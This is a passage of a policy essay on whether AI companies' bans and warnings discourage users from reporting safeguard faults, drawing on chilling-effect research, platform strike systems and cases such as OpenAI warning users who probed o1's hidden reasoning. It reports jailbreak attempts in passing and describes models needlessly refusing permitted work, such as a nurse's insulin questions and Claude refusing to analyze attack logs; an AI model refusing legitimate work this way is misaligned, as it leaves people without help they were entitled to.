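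According to Penney, a general law has only a weak chilling effect, while a threat aimed at a particular person has a strong one. He told Hendrix (2026) in the interview *A Roadmap for Confronting the Chilling Effects of Censorship* that four factors increase the effect: observation, uncertainty, personal threats, and the power of whoever makes them. Chen (2026) notes in *Book review* that Penney ranks personal threats as the strongest. If he is right, a termination clause in the terms of service would silence few people, but an email warning a user about one of their own conversations could silence that user for a long time.

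The other three factors also apply to chatbot accounts. Users know that the company may review what they type, that the rules leave a lot to its judgment, and that it can close their accounts. The law scholars Margot Kaminski and Shane Witnov had already linked observation to conformity in *The Conforming Effect* (2015). Some of the psychology behind this link is uncertain, however. Several experiments found that people behave better in front of a picture of watching eyes, but Penney acknowledges that later studies cast doubt on the effect in some settings.

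Penney's case against deterrence is also weaker for safety reports. Much of the research he cites is about crime, and people often commit crimes in a hurry, or while drunk or angry. Someone deciding whether to email a company about a filter can take days, which leaves more time to weigh the risks and benefits, and also to read the terms of service or alarming forum threads.

Both theories can be partly right. Penney told Hendrix that research had weakened deterrence theory but "not fully discredited" it. In his article, he expects deterrence to work better when enforcement is personal, swift and likely. An automated ban is personal and swift. A user who has received one warning has a much better idea of the penalty than one who has never thought about it, and may start to weigh the risk.

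The theories lead to different advice, though. If Schauer is right, replacing permanent bans with short suspensions should bring a company more reports once users know about the change. Announcing the change may achieve little on its own if Penney is right, and the company would do better to make its rules clearer and let users see others report faults without being punished.

In either case, users have to know about the change. A company that became more lenient without telling users would gain nothing from people who had never heard of chatbot bans, or from people who had read about a wrongful ban and still expected to be banned.

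### Leaving without complaining

Besides reporting a fault or putting up with it, a user can leave. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that people respond to a declining business or organization mainly by leaving, which he called exit, or by complaining and trying to change it, which he called voice. Loyalty makes people slower to leave and more inclined to complain first.

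Hirschman got the idea from Nigeria's railways, which stayed bad even though they were losing freight to trucks. The customers who cared most about good service, and who would have complained the loudest, were the first to switch. The railway could get by without their money because the state supported it, and it no longer heard their complaints.

A chatbot user can switch much more easily than a Nigerian peanut shipper could. After a third needless refusal, the nurse can open a rival's website and have her answer in a minute. Complaining takes longer, may achieve nothing and, if she fears a ban, seems to put her account at risk. That fear discourages complaining without making it harder to leave, so it pushes people toward leaving.

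If the user cancels her subscription, the company can't tell from the cancellation whether she was fed up with refusals or had found a cheaper product. She might instead keep the account for writing letters and take her medical questions elsewhere. The company would then notice only that people were asking fewer questions about insulin, and might take this as a sign that its classifier was deterring people who wanted to use insulin as a poison.

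A good alternative also lowers v for those who stay, so they have less to lose from a ban, but it gives them less reason to help fix a product they can easily leave. The users who depend most on an account have the most to lose and often the most to gain from a fix. In the worked example, where a report has a 5% chance of bringing a fix and a 2% chance of bringing a permanent ban, the fix would have to be worth more than 40 a month to justify the risk to an account worth 100. A nurse whose questions the model keeps refusing might value it that highly, but someone who gets a silly refusal twice a year wouldn't.

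### Silence without fear, and reports despite it

Many users would keep quiet even if no company had ever banned anyone. Writing a good report takes time, and most of the benefit goes to other people. A user who thinks nobody will read the report expects no net benefit from writing it, and so won't report however small the risk of a ban.

Suppose 1,000 people notice the same fault and 900 of them would never bother to report it. Removing all fear of a ban would then gain the company at most 100 reports. Those could still be valuable, because an engineer may need only one good report to fix a fault. But a company that receives no reports shouldn't assume that fear is the reason.

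A company can try to tell fear from indifference by comparing how often users report safeguard failures and ordinary bugs, such as a broken upload button, which nobody fears reporting. If users report 1% of both, fear probably explains little. If they report 1% of broken buttons, 1% of needless refusals and almost no successful jailbreaks, fear becomes a more likely explanation. But people who jailbreak a model may also keep quiet because they want the method to keep working. The company could separate these two explanations by promising a random group of users that it won't penalize them for what they report, and checking whether that group reports jailbreaks at a higher rate than other users.

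Other people report faults at considerable risk because they think it is right. A sense of duty adds to b, perhaps a lot. Someone who discovers that a model gives workable instructions for poisoning a water supply may feel obliged to tell the company, even at an expected loss of 200. The research that Penney uses against deterrence theory supports this possibility, because it found that moral values and a belief that the rules are fair often influence behavior more than penalties do. But users who consider a company's bans arbitrary may feel less obliged to report faults to it.

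Users who fear a ban are probably more likely to report a grave failure out of duty than a moderate one. Few people will feel morally bound to risk their account because a model writes slightly too convincing phishing emails. Those who do can also satisfy their conscience by telling a journalist or posting the prompt under a false name, instead of telling the company. The company may then learn about the fault at the same time as people who want to exploit it.

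## Evidence that AI users hold back

A company can't count the reports that users were too afraid to send. Researchers who study chilling effects face the same problem and have tried several ways to work around it.

### Ways to measure silence

The simplest way to find out whether people held back is to ask them. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, quotes the privacy scholar Daniel Solove's objection that anyone could then claim a chilling effect. Solove also thought it impractical to demand better evidence, because nobody can observe what a person would have said without the threat.

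*Supporting Informed Self-Disclosure* (2026) instead asked people what a fictional character would do. The character, a woman writing a Reddit post, sees an AI estimate of how many people match the personal details in it, such as 20 worldwide. The researchers classed rewording the risky parts as moderate self-censorship, and not posting, deleting the post later or leaving Reddit as extreme. The same method would suit a story about a tester who has got a model to write a phishing email and is deciding whether to tell the company. It could also detect partial silence, such as a report that leaves out the prompts. But people may imagine a character who is braver or more cautious than they are.

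Before-and-after comparisons rely on what people do. Researchers pick a moment when a threat became widely known and check whether people suddenly did less of what it might discourage. They also need to check a behavior the threat shouldn't affect, because people may have changed for other reasons.

An experiment that varies the stated penalty would show most clearly whether the threat of a permanent ban discourages users from reporting faults. A company could randomly assign users to be told that violations bring either a permanent ban or a one-month suspension, then compare the number of fault reports from each group. If 1% of the first group and 1.5% of the second would report a fault, the company would need about 7,700 users in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. OpenAI has far more users than that, but outsiders can't change its penalties. I found no published experiment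 of this kind on chatbot users.

Yoan Hermstrüwer and Stephan Dickert ran an experiment in 2013 on a different threat, the risk that others would see one's embarrassing behavior online. According to Penney, they found little evidence of a chilling effect. But participants could choose whether to accept the risk, and those who did may already have been conformists.

### Wikipedia after the surveillance revelations

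In June 2013, newspapers used documents leaked by Edward Snowden to reveal that the US National Security Agency was monitoring internet traffic on a huge scale. Penney wanted to know whether the news put people off reading about terrorism on Wikipedia.

Penney started with keywords that the Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack", and found 48 matching articles on the English Wikipedia. Together they had over 81 million views from January 2012 to August 2014. He also recruited 415 people online to rate how sensitive the topics were. When he asked how likely they would be to avoid a topic if they knew the government was monitoring people online, their average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). Penney considered this noteworthy, but it is below the midpoint of 3.

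Average monthly views of the 48 articles fell by 19% after the revelations, from 2.78 million to 2.25 million. An average can't distinguish a sudden fall from a decline that was already under way, so Penney fitted a regression of this form:

views = β₀ + β₁ × (month) + β₂ × (1 if after the revelations, otherwise 0) + β₃ × (months since the revelations) + error

This fits one line to the months before June 2013 and another to the months after. β₂, the gap between the lines, is the immediate effect, and β₃, the change in slope, shows whether the effect grew or faded.

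| Wikipedia articles | Drop in June 2013 | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| 48 on terrorism | 34% | Yes |
| The same without the article on Hamas | 24% | Yes |
| The 30 most sensitive on terrorism | 26% | Yes |
| 23 on domestic security | 19% | No |
| 34 on infrastructure | 2% | No |
| All articles in English | 15% | Yes |

The article on Hamas distorted the first result. Its views jumped during two conflicts in Gaza, reaching 1.2 million in July 2014, compared with about 72,000 in a normal month. When that article is excluded, monthly views of the terrorism articles were rising by about 41,000 a month before the revelations and falling by about 26,000 a month afterwards, which suggests a lasting effect.

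English Wikipedia as a whole lost about 15% of its views in June 2013, so only around 10 percentage points of the 26% drop in views of the terrorism articles were specific to terrorism. Views of the domestic security articles, which Penney expected to be unaffected, fell by 19%, uncomfortably close to the drop for terrorism. When he corrected for autocorrelation (the tendency of one month's figure to resemble the last), the drops were 7% for domestic security and 25% for terrorism. But he analyzed each group separately, and finding a statistically significant drop in only one of them doesn't prove that the two differ.

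The timing may also exaggerate the effect. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 probably sent people to articles about terrorism, and some of that interest would have faded by June even without news about surveillance.

Penney acknowledges that he had no true control group, because the surveillance could affect everyone. He also acknowledges that readers may have found the same information elsewhere. Other researchers found smaller or shorter effects. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found a drop of about 5% in Google searches for sensitive terms. Sören Preibusch studied Bing searches and use of the anonymous browser Tor, and found that people changed their behavior at first but that the change "faded quickly".

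Even if fear caused the entire 10-point drop, most people kept reading. Someone reporting a jailbreak has more reason to be afraid than someone reading about dirty bombs, because the report reveals that they broke a rule. But an AI company can't imprison anyone, though it can close their account. Penney's study makes a chilling effect on safety reports more plausible, but gives little idea of how large it might be.

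### Chatbot users who worry but share anyway

Recent research on chatbot users deals mostly with privacy. *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) looked at women who asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health. The women worried about surveillance and prosecution but still shared sensitive details. The chatbots' follow-up questions led them to share more, because the exchange felt like a conversation with an attentive partner. The researchers' explanation is that people weigh the benefits of sharing against the risks.

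The study covered women who used chatbots, so it would have missed anyone too worried to try one. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025) has a similar limitation. It asked chatbot users how often they enter things like bank account numbers or customer information, and who they think can see what they type, so it reveals little about what they withhold.

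What people say about privacy often differs from what they do, a gap that psychologists and economists call the privacy paradox. This gap is a reason for caution about the cases below, where the evidence of fear is mostly social media posts.

### OpenAI's warnings about o1

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that reasons before answering. Users could see only a summary of the reasoning, written by a second model. Some tried to see the original reasoning. According to eDiscovery Today's *OpenAI Has Threatened to Ban Users* (2024), OpenAI told them by email that it had flagged their requests for circumventing safeguards, asked them to "halt this activity" and warned that they could lose access to the model after further violations.

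One recipient was Marco Figueroa, who manages Mozilla's bug bounty programs for generative AI. In *OpenAI Threatens People Who Try to Probe New ChatGPT Models*, Lodhi quotes his complaint that he was now on the "get banned list" and his plea to OpenAI that "we are researching for good!"

Figueroa said he had been jailbreaking the model. Three other users said OpenAI flagged them just for mentioning "reasoning trace", and another blamed the words "internal reasoning". They couldn't see what had triggered the warning, but their accounts are more credible because several named the same phrase.

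According to Landymore's *OpenAI Threatening to Ban Users for Asking Strawberry About Its Reasoning*, OpenAI hid the model's reasoning so that its own developers could read the unfiltered thoughts, which might break its safety policies, without showing them to the public. The company also admitted that it wanted to keep a competitive advantage. Neither reason requires warning users for typing a particular phrase.

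A warning about one's own prompts is the kind of personal threat that Penney considers most chilling. Yet recipients promptly complained about it on social media. On OpenAI's own forum, a user in the thread *Flagged for potentially violating our usage policy* criticized the company for "lots of false positives" and for ignoring a problem that had lasted a month. The warnings didn't stop everyone from complaining, but they may have stopped people from testing the model and telling OpenAI what they found. OpenAI could check this by comparing what the recipients did before and after the email.

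### A report that followed a ban

Mark Russo was developing an app that detects nude images on a user's own device. To test it, he used NudeNet, a dataset of more than 700,000 images that academic papers often cite. He unzipped it into his Google Drive, and Google soon suspended his account. He lost access to all his Google services on 31 July 2025. According to 404 Media's *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data*, Google said the account contained material involving "a child being sexually abused or exploited".

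Russo says he did not know that the NudeNet dataset contained images of child sexual abuse. He alerted the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which analyzed the dataset and confirmed that it did. His tip eventually led to the dataset's removal from the academic site that distributed it, but he remained locked out of his accounts for months. He called the ban "devastating".

Google correctly judged the images but, if Russo is telling the truth, misjudged him. The suspension can hardly have been retaliation for his report, because it came first. It may even have prompted the report, by alerting him to the images and leaving little else that Google could take from him.

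If a developer who has read Russo's story and still has a Google account finds similar images in a dataset, they may prefer to delete everything and tell nobody, because reporting the images means admitting to having stored them. No such case is publicly known, but people who do this would be unlikely to disclose it.

### Banned for taking apart a television

In October 2026, a security researcher who posts on X as log4j used OpenAI's Codex to reverse-engineer the software on his Samsung television. The Chinese news site ifeng gives the fullest account in *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026). On 23 October, two days after he published his work, OpenAI deactivated his account for "cyber abuse", and he lost about $500 in credit. He insisted that he had used OpenAI's models only to analyze his own devices, never to hunt for malicious vulnerabilities or write exploits.

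Koebler (2026) reports in *'Reverse Engineer Anything'* that other people who had reverse-engineered hardware or their own code received warnings or restrictions. Tarun Gogineni, an engineer at OpenAI, replied to critics on 26 October that the blocks were "mostly accidental", that OpenAI didn't prohibit reverse engineering with Codex, and that it was fixing the problem. On 3 November, OpenAI emailed log4j an apology, said it had "incorrectly deactivated" his account, and restored his access. The email didn't mention reverse engineering or any change of policy.

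OpenAI says the ban was a mistake, but its cause is less certain. *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering*, an article on a VPN review site, dates the first reports of such bans to 12 October, before log4j published. That is evidence against retaliation, even though the ban came two days after publication. A classifier that confused reverse engineering with hacking would explain all the bans. Koebler suspects that AI companies are protecting device manufacturers, but OpenAI's apology makes this less likely in its case.

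Koebler also found people moving to models that wouldn't lock them out or force them to work around guardrails. Some had lost their accounts or received warnings, while others had only had requests refused by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. It is hard to tell how many left because they feared a ban and how many were just tired of refusals.

Refusals alone can drive users to other models. According to 凤凰网, the AI company Hugging Face tried to use Claude to investigate a break-in by one of OpenAI's internal models. Claude often refused because it treated logs of the attack as an attack. Hugging Face switched to an open model on its own machines, which also kept the attack data and login details in-house. When people switch to running a model on their own computers, OpenAI and Anthropic no longer see their prompts or thumbs-down ratings.

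### Fear of losing a Google account

On 28 November 2026, a developer called Noah posted a screenshot of his disabled Google account, and millions of people saw it. *A Google account ban just went viral* (Sharma, 2026) reports his claim that Google's coding app, Antigravity, required an identity check before he could use its models, and that he lost the account while trying to complete it.

Many developers took this as proof that they could lose their email and photos by using a Gemini subscription. Steve Ruiz, the founder of the software company Tldraw, wrote that he was "actually terrified" of using his subscription. The programmer Steve Yegge said it would be months before he considered a Google model again. Others suggested trying new Gemini models only from a burner account.

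Google restored Noah's account within a day. On 30 November, it said it had suspended the account by mistake after a system that looks for hijacked accounts wrongly flagged it, and that the suspension had "nothing to do with AI usage". It added that people who misuse Gemini or Antigravity normally get a warning first and then lose access only to that service. Outsiders can't check this explanation, but it is consistent with Noah's story, since the system may have reacted to something about the identity check rather than to anything he asked a model.

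Another developer, Ed Andersen, reported that Google had frozen his payments account when he tried to buy fried chicken, which stopped his advertising and YouTube income. He said he wouldn't use Gemini until Google fixed the problem, although his story didn't involve AI. As the story spread, people came to believe that he had lost his entire Google account, which he hadn't said.

So a mistake in an unrelated security system was enough to make developers afraid of using a chatbot. Much of their reaction seems to come from how much they could lose, whereas a developer banned from Claude or Codex would lose only a coding tool. A Gemini ban would be about as mild under Google's policy of disabling only the AI service, but the policy reassures only people who know about it and trust Google to follow it.

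The developers were talking about using Gemini, not about reporting its faults. Those who stay away from it will have no faults to report, while those who switch to burner accounts might report more than before, since they risk little by admitting to a jailbreak. But the developers may not have done what they said they would during the outcry, and only Google can see how many did.

### Anthropic's rule against cruelty to its models

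Anthropic's ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward its models took effect on 12 November 2026. A user who has just received a third pointless refusal may well be abusive, so the rule could seem like a threat to the people who notice poorly calibrated safeguards.

Kimmins (2026), in *AI Giant Bans Users Who Bully Its Chatbot*, writes that Anthropic intends the rule only for extreme cases where people are repeatedly cruel "with no discernible purpose". The rule exempts ordinary frustration, pushback, dark creative themes, and testing and research. The nurse from the earlier examples can therefore swear at Claude for refusing to discuss insulin, because her purpose is obviously to get an answer. Anthropic still enforces the rule mainly through Claude's ability to end abusive conversations, introduced in August 2025, so most users who go too far would lose a conversation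 rather than an account.

The rule also concerns only how people treat the model, so an angry email to Anthropic's safety address doesn't count as cruelty to Claude. But pressing the thumbs-down button gives Anthropic a copy of the conversation, including any insults. A user who remembers a headline about banned bullies but not the exemptions might hesitate to press it after insulting Claude. Kimmins points out that it isn't clear how Anthropic will tell frustration from gratuitous cruelty, and in Schauer's theory vague rules are one of the things that make people hold back.

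Still, the cruelty rule will probably discourage swearing more than reporting. Testers have more to fear from Anthropic's older rule against unauthorized jailbreaking, which the new exemption for testing doesn't appear to relax. No figures on the cruelty rule's effect had turned up by early December 2026.

### Fear, avoidance and missing reports

The people in these cases expressed fear, avoided products and complained loudly. None of them admitted to finding a faulty safeguard and hiding it from the company. But someone who had done so would have little reason to post about it on X, so cases that reach the news overrepresent people who speak up. (Surveys and interviews of security researchers, discussed later, give a better view of those who don't.)

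No company appears to have published a count of safety reports before and after a well-known ban, which could help show whether fear of bans reduces reporting. OpenAI could look for a drop in its own records by counting Codex users' complaints about refused reverse-engineering requests in the weeks before and after log4j lost his account. It could then compare any change with the change in complaints about refusals on unrelated subjects.

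Even then, the count would be hard to interpret. Publicity about the ban may have encouraged complaints from people who would otherwise have stayed quiet, which would hide a chilling effect. People who switched to other models would also have stopped complaining to OpenAI, which would look like a chilling effect even if none of them was afraid. OpenAI could partly correct for this switching by counting only people who kept using Codex as much as before.

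## Temporary suspensions, expiring strikes and probation

According to the formulas above, a user who risks losing an account for a week has much less reason to hide a fault than one who risks losing it permanently. Video and social media platforms have used temporary penalties for years, and some have published figures on how often people break the rules again. Hardly anyone has measured whether people report more faults under temporary penalties.

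### Suspensions and strikes

YouTube combines short suspensions with strikes against a channel. Each strike expires after 90 days. A first violation usually brings only a warning. After another, YouTube gives the channel a strike and stops its owner from uploading, streaming or posting for a week. A second strike within 90 days brings a two-week suspension, and a third may bring permanent removal. Privileges return automatically after a suspension.

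Facebook used to block people from posting for 30 days after only a few violations. In *How We're Improving Facebook's Penalty System*, Bickert (2023), Meta's vice president of content policy, announced that the company would start with warnings and explanations and typically restrict accounts only from the seventh violation. Serious violations, such as terrorism and child exploitation, would still have immediate consequences. Bickert admitted that the long blocks had made it harder to spot violation trends and had sometimes let bad actors stay longer, presumably because people who can't post can't collect the strikes that would get them removed.

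Suspending a chatbot user hides information in the same way. If an AI company suspends the nurse for a week, she can't send the follow-up questions that would clear her until she returns. She can still find the conversation that led to the suspension then, so the company gets her complaint a week late rather than not at all.

OpenAI also has a milder measure for accounts that send many risky-looking requests about cybersecurity or biology. It may temporarily run extra checks on everything the user asks two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra. The checks stop once the period ends and the user's recent activity looks safe enough, but new risky requests can extend the period. This is close to probation, because the user keeps the account and OpenAI still sees what they type. However, the checks might never end for a microbiologist who asks about pathogens every day.

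According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a developer organization whose requests to GPT-5 repeatedly look dangerous gets an error and a warning email. It usually has seven days to stop such requests before it loses access to the model. It can use that week to find the customer responsible or to tell OpenAI that the classifier flagged the requests by mistake.

### Courses that clear a warning

Since 2023, many YouTube creators who receive a warning have been able to take a short course on the policy they broke. As YouTube's *An update to Community Guidelines warnings* explains, the warning used to stay on a channel for life. Now it disappears if the creator completes the course and doesn't break the same policy for 90 days. A creator who breaks it again within those 90 days gets a strike.

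Meta's *Expanding our focus on better explaining our policies* (2024) describes a course that removes a user's first strike, and any restrictions that came with it, as soon as the user finishes. Users can take the course once in 12 months, but not after the most serious violations, such as sexual exploitation or selling high-risk drugs.

Courses could make it harder for a company to find its own mistakes. Meta lets users either appeal a warning or take a course to remove it. An innocent user in a hurry may well take the course, because it is certain to remove the warning and an appeal isn't. If the nurse did this, the company would keep a record of a violation that she had apparently accepted. An AI company could avoid this problem by asking users at the end of the course whether they think the warning was a mistake, and reviewing a sample of the cases where they say yes.

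### Losing only one service

Google changed the terms of its coding app Antigravity a few days after the outcry over Noah's disabled account. Under the new terms, a violation may lead to suspension from Antigravity but "will have no impact on your broader Google account" (Sharma, 2026, *Google makes an important promise after account ban controversy*). A suspended user keeps their email and photos and can appeal to get Antigravity back. The terms set no end date for suspensions. They explicitly allow several ways of connecting Antigravity to other coding tools that were previously unclear, so fewer users should get suspended by accident.

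The promise covers people who break Antigravity's rules, so it would not have helped Noah, whose account Google mistakenly suspended for an unrelated reason. Sharma points out that Noah had a huge audience for his complaint and could reach a Google DeepMind employee, while most suspended users can only fill in the appeal form.

A company can also limit a penalty to one person. OpenAI may temporarily revoke access to some models when it detects suspicious cybersecurity activity. If a developer has given each of its users an identifier, OpenAI may cut off only the user concerned. Without identifiers, the whole organization may lose access. An employee there who has found a fault in a model might keep quiet to protect colleagues, even if they would willingly risk their own access.

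### Coming back after a ban

YouTube's channel terminations used to be permanent unless the owner won an appeal, and most appeals failed. In October 2025, according to *The latest news we announced in October*, YouTube began a pilot program that lets some terminated creators request a new channel after one year. They start without their old subscribers but may re-upload old videos that follow the rules. YouTube excludes creators it terminated for copyright infringement or under its creator responsibility policies. It also considers how severe or persistent the violations were and whether the person may still harm others, for example by endangering children.

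No figures on how returning creators behave had been found by early December 2026. A year's wait would also be too long for most reports about AI safeguards, because the company may have replaced both the model and the filter by then.

Google has let some people back into Antigravity within days, but they didn't always know what they had done wrong. In *Appeal*, a post on Google's developer forum, a subscriber blamed a first suspension on a third-party tool, promised not to use it and got access back in three days. The subscriber later concluded that the real cause was a plugin that sent automatic messages to reset usage limits. The plugin was still running, so Google suspended the account again, and the subscriber looked like a repeat offender despite having tried to fix the problem.

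The company may learn as little as the user. *False Positive ToS Restriction Appeal*, another post on the forum, complained that the reinstatement form had a checkbox but no space to explain anything. From a form like that, Google learns who wants to come back, but not whether it was right to suspend them. In *Account Suspended for Gemini CLI / Antigravity*, a Google representative announced that everyone affected by recent bans over third-party tools would be unbanned automatically. One user got back in, then received a notice of "abusive activity" from Google's cloud service, which they called a second false ban within 48 hours. Both complaints give only the user's side, and Google may have had reasons the users didn't know about.

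### Whether people break the rules again

Meta found that nearly 80% of users with few strikes did not break its rules again within 60 days. YouTube reports that more than 80% of creators who receive a warning never violate its policies again. Neither company compared them with similar users who received no warning. If 75% would have followed the rules anyway, the warning changed the behavior of only about 5%. Some users with no further recorded violations may have quit, broken the rules again without getting caught, or never broken them in the first place.

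Meta also reported that people who used its course to remove a strike became less likely to violate the same policy again. But people who choose to take a course are probably more eager than most to follow the rules.

*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) uses a much stronger method than the companies' percentages. The study wasn't fully independent, because Cheng worked at Meta and West's university lab had received gifts from Facebook. Facebook's classifier scored comments for violence and incitement, and Facebook automatically deleted those above a cutoff. Comments just above and just below the cutoff are nearly identical, so a sudden difference in what the commenters did next probably results from the deletion.

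Facebook also deleted some comments below the cutoff for other reasons, such as complaints from users, and spared some above it. The researchers corrected for this with the following formula:

effect of deletion = (jump in later violations at the cutoff) ÷ (jump in the chance of deletion at the cutoff)

For example, if later violations fell by 0.06 per user at the cutoff and the chance of deletion rose by 50 percentage points, the estimated effect of a deletion would be 0.12 fewer violations.

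The data covered 412 million comments by 1.3 million American users in the summer of 2022. Facebook warned first-time offenders when it deleted their comment. Repeat offenders also could not post for 24 hours, and the researchers excluded those hours from the follow-up period. A violation here means a later comment that Facebook hid or deleted.

| Days afterward | Violations after a warning | All comments and posts after a warning | Violations after a 24-hour suspension |
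|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | −0.12 | −4.6 | −0.11 |
| 14 | −0.14 | −5.7 | −0.16 |
| 21 | −0.20 | −4.0 (not significant) | −0.17 (not significant) |
| 28 | −0.19 | −2.0 (not significant) | −0.28 |

First-time offenders just below the cutoff averaged 0.23 violations and 13 comments in a week. Compared with that, a deletion with a warning roughly halved violations and reduced commenting by about a third. The drop in violations lasted the full four weeks, while the drop in commenting seems to have faded. The drop in commenting is the closest the study comes to measuring a chilling effect, because people also held back from permitted comments.

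The table doesn't show that suspensions work better than warnings, because the two groups are made up of different people and the margins of error overlap heavily. The study also couldn't compare deletion with doing nothing, since Facebook hid most comments that scored just below the cutoff.

*Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (2019) found similar effects on ChangeMyView, a debating community on Reddit where human moderators decide what to remove. Moderators took some time to remove a comment, so the researchers could compare what the commenter wrote just before the removal with what they wrote just after. People broke the rules less often after a removal, especially in discussions other than the one where they had lost a comment.

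The best evidence on longer penalties comes from Wikipedia, where moderators can temporarily block editors. *Trajectories of Blocked Community Members* (Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2019) followed 6,026 editors after their first block, which typically lasted a day. It found no significant difference in reoffending between editors blocked for up to a day and those blocked for longer. But 30% of those with longer blocks quit within a month, compared with 24% of the others. Moderators may have given longer blocks to people who were more likely to reoffend, which could hide a deterrent effect.

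The study's introduction says 18% of "established members" reoffended within six months, while its results give 38.5% for all the editors studied. The higher figure fits the rest of the data better, because just over half of the editors eventually received another block and half of those received it within 32 days, so about 26% had reoffended after a month.

Editors who apologized were less likely to reoffend, and those who openly challenged the block were more likely to. Moderators shortened the blocks of about 15% of editors, typically by less than a day, and those editors reoffended much less. So whether editors thought the block was fair may have mattered more than how long it lasted. But moderators may also have been good at picking editors who wouldn't have reoffended anyway.

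None of these studies counted reports of faulty moderation. A penalty could reduce both violations and reports, but the company's reoffending figures would show only the drop in violations. An AI company that introduces expiring strikes should also track how many useful fault reports it gets per active user, including from people who already have a strike.

### Why certainty matters more than severity

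Criminologists have generally found that a higher chance of getting caught deters crime more reliably than a harsher sentence. The formula for expected loss doesn't predict this, because doubling the chance of a penalty has the same effect as doubling its size. But people who break a rule often don't expect to get caught, so they hardly think about the punishment. Many also don't know what it is. And a longer punishment mostly adds time in the distant future, which impatient people care little about.

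Permanent bans may also affect the wrong people most, because patient users lose more from them than impatient ones. The user in the earlier example values each month of access 1% less than the month before, so they would lose 100 times as much from a permanent ban as from a one-month suspension. Someone who values each month 20% less than the one before would lose only five times as much. It is plausible but untested that people who write careful fault reports are more patient than people who misuse a model on a whim. If they are, replacing the suspension with a ban adds far more to the reporters' fear than to the violators'.

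Milder penalties can also make enforcement more certain. A company that bans people permanently has to set a high cutoff for its classifier, because each mistake does so much harm to an innocent user. It can send warnings on weaker evidence, so it can respond to more of the real violations. But more innocent people then receive warnings, and Penney considers personal warnings especially chilling.

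### What a company learns from probation

In the earlier example, a company banned 14,450 accounts, of which 4,950 were innocent. Suppose it instead puts them all on probation for 60 days and bans only those its classifier flags again. If the classifier flags 60% of the violators and 2% of the innocent users, the company bans 5,700 violators and 99 innocent users. Fewer than 2% of its bans are then wrong, compared with 34% before.

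This works only if the classifier's second mistake is independent of its first. The nurse will probably ask about insulin again, and the classifier will probably make the same mistake. If it flags 40% of the innocent users a second time, the company bans 1,980 of them, and 26% of its bans are wrong. Counting the same error three times gives the company false confidence, so a person, or at least a different kind of classifier, should check the second flag.

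Even in the better case, 3,800 violators get through probation without another flag. Some may have reformed, but others may have learned what triggers the classifier. The company can at least study their conversations, which it couldn't do after a ban. It also gets harmless conversations from 4,851 innocent users, which it can use to train a better classifier.

### Reporting a fault on the last strike

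Probation can also deter users from reporting safety failures, because a user on their last strike who reports a jailbreak risks losing their account, while one with a clean record may risk only a warning. Users on probation may also know the most about miscalibrated safeguards, because they include the innocent people that the safeguards keep flagging.

Expiring strikes help somewhat, since a user can wait until a strike expires and then report the fault. But if strikes last 90 days, the company might get the report three months late, and anyone else who found the fault could exploit it in the meantime.

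Several terms would reduce the risk of reporting:

- The company counts all attempts at the same test as one violation. Otherwise, the tester who asked for a phishing email in thirteen ways could go from a clean record to a ban in one afternoon.
- A fault report never triggers the final step by itself. A violation that the company learns about only from the report could bring a short suspension at most, unless the user caused serious harm or keeps reporting the same kind of violation to escape punishment.
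- Probation ends on a fixed date, and a flag that turns out to be wrong doesn't extend it.
- The user learns which conduct caused the penalty. OpenAI's *Why Did I Receive a Warning About My Account?* lists common reasons for warnings, but someone on probation needs to know which one applies to them.
- The user can still send feedback and see the conversation in question while under a restriction.

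The second term would let a user break a rule, report it and receive only a light penalty. The company would have to accept some of this in return for the reports, so it should exclude topics such as nerve agents from the term, because a single successful attempt there could be a disaster.

### The case for permanent bans

Deterrence is irrelevant when the next violation could kill people. A company that catches someone planning an attack wants that person off its service and can't treat a second attempt as useful data.

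The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, considered such a case in *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026). An Instagram user with more than 70,000 followers had posted images of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. Meta had already restricted his account ten times, seven of them for 30 days, but his behavior did not change. The board upheld Meta's decision to disable the account permanently. Meta also disabled other accounts linked to him, two of which had targeted the same journalist. He carried on elsewhere, but with a much smaller audience.

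Those ten restrictions are weaker evidence against temporary penalties than they seem, because they only stopped the user from streaming live, and he had made the threats in ordinary posts. Meta told the Oversight Board that it doesn't temporarily suspend Instagram accounts for breaking its rules. The board suggested making an account read-only for a while, and thought that a long but temporary suspension might sometimes be better than a ban, even for very serious violations.

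Organized abusers can exploit second chances on a large scale. Suppose a scammer has 1,000 accounts. If the company bans each account at its first detected violation, it has to detect 1,000 violations to remove them all. If each account gets a warning and three strikes, it has to detect 4,000, and the scammer can switch between accounts while some of them are suspended. If new accounts are free, even permanent bans barely hinder the scammer, so the company has to recognize the person behind the accounts. Once it has done that, it has no reason to give each new account a clean record.

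Expelling people can also remove some of the worst behavior from a service. *The Great Ban* found that after Reddit closed a large number of communities, the members who left the site had been more toxic than those who stayed. But a minority of the 13,963 who stayed became much more toxic, apparently out of resentment. Reddit had closed communities rather than individual accounts, so these findings may not apply to people who lose an account over their own conduct.

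Second chances also cost money, since somebody has to review the accounts. If 5% of the 11.4 million accounts that Anthropic banned in early 2026 deserved probation and each took five minutes to review, the work would take 47,500 hours, or about 50 full-time employees for half a year. Anthropic could afford that, but giving every fake account the same review would take 20 times as many people and achieve very little.

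One compromise is to reserve permanent bans for violations that are both grave and well proven, but a company may also need to act quickly on weak evidence of a terrible plan. If there is a 5% chance that a user is trying to make a nerve agent, the company should cut off access immediately, even though it would be wrong about 19 out of 20 such users. It can do this by suspending the user while it reviews the case, which protects the public as well as a permanent ban would for as long as the suspension lasts. The company can therefore decide how fast to act based on how grave the suspected violation is, and whether to let the user return based on how confident it is that the violation occurred.

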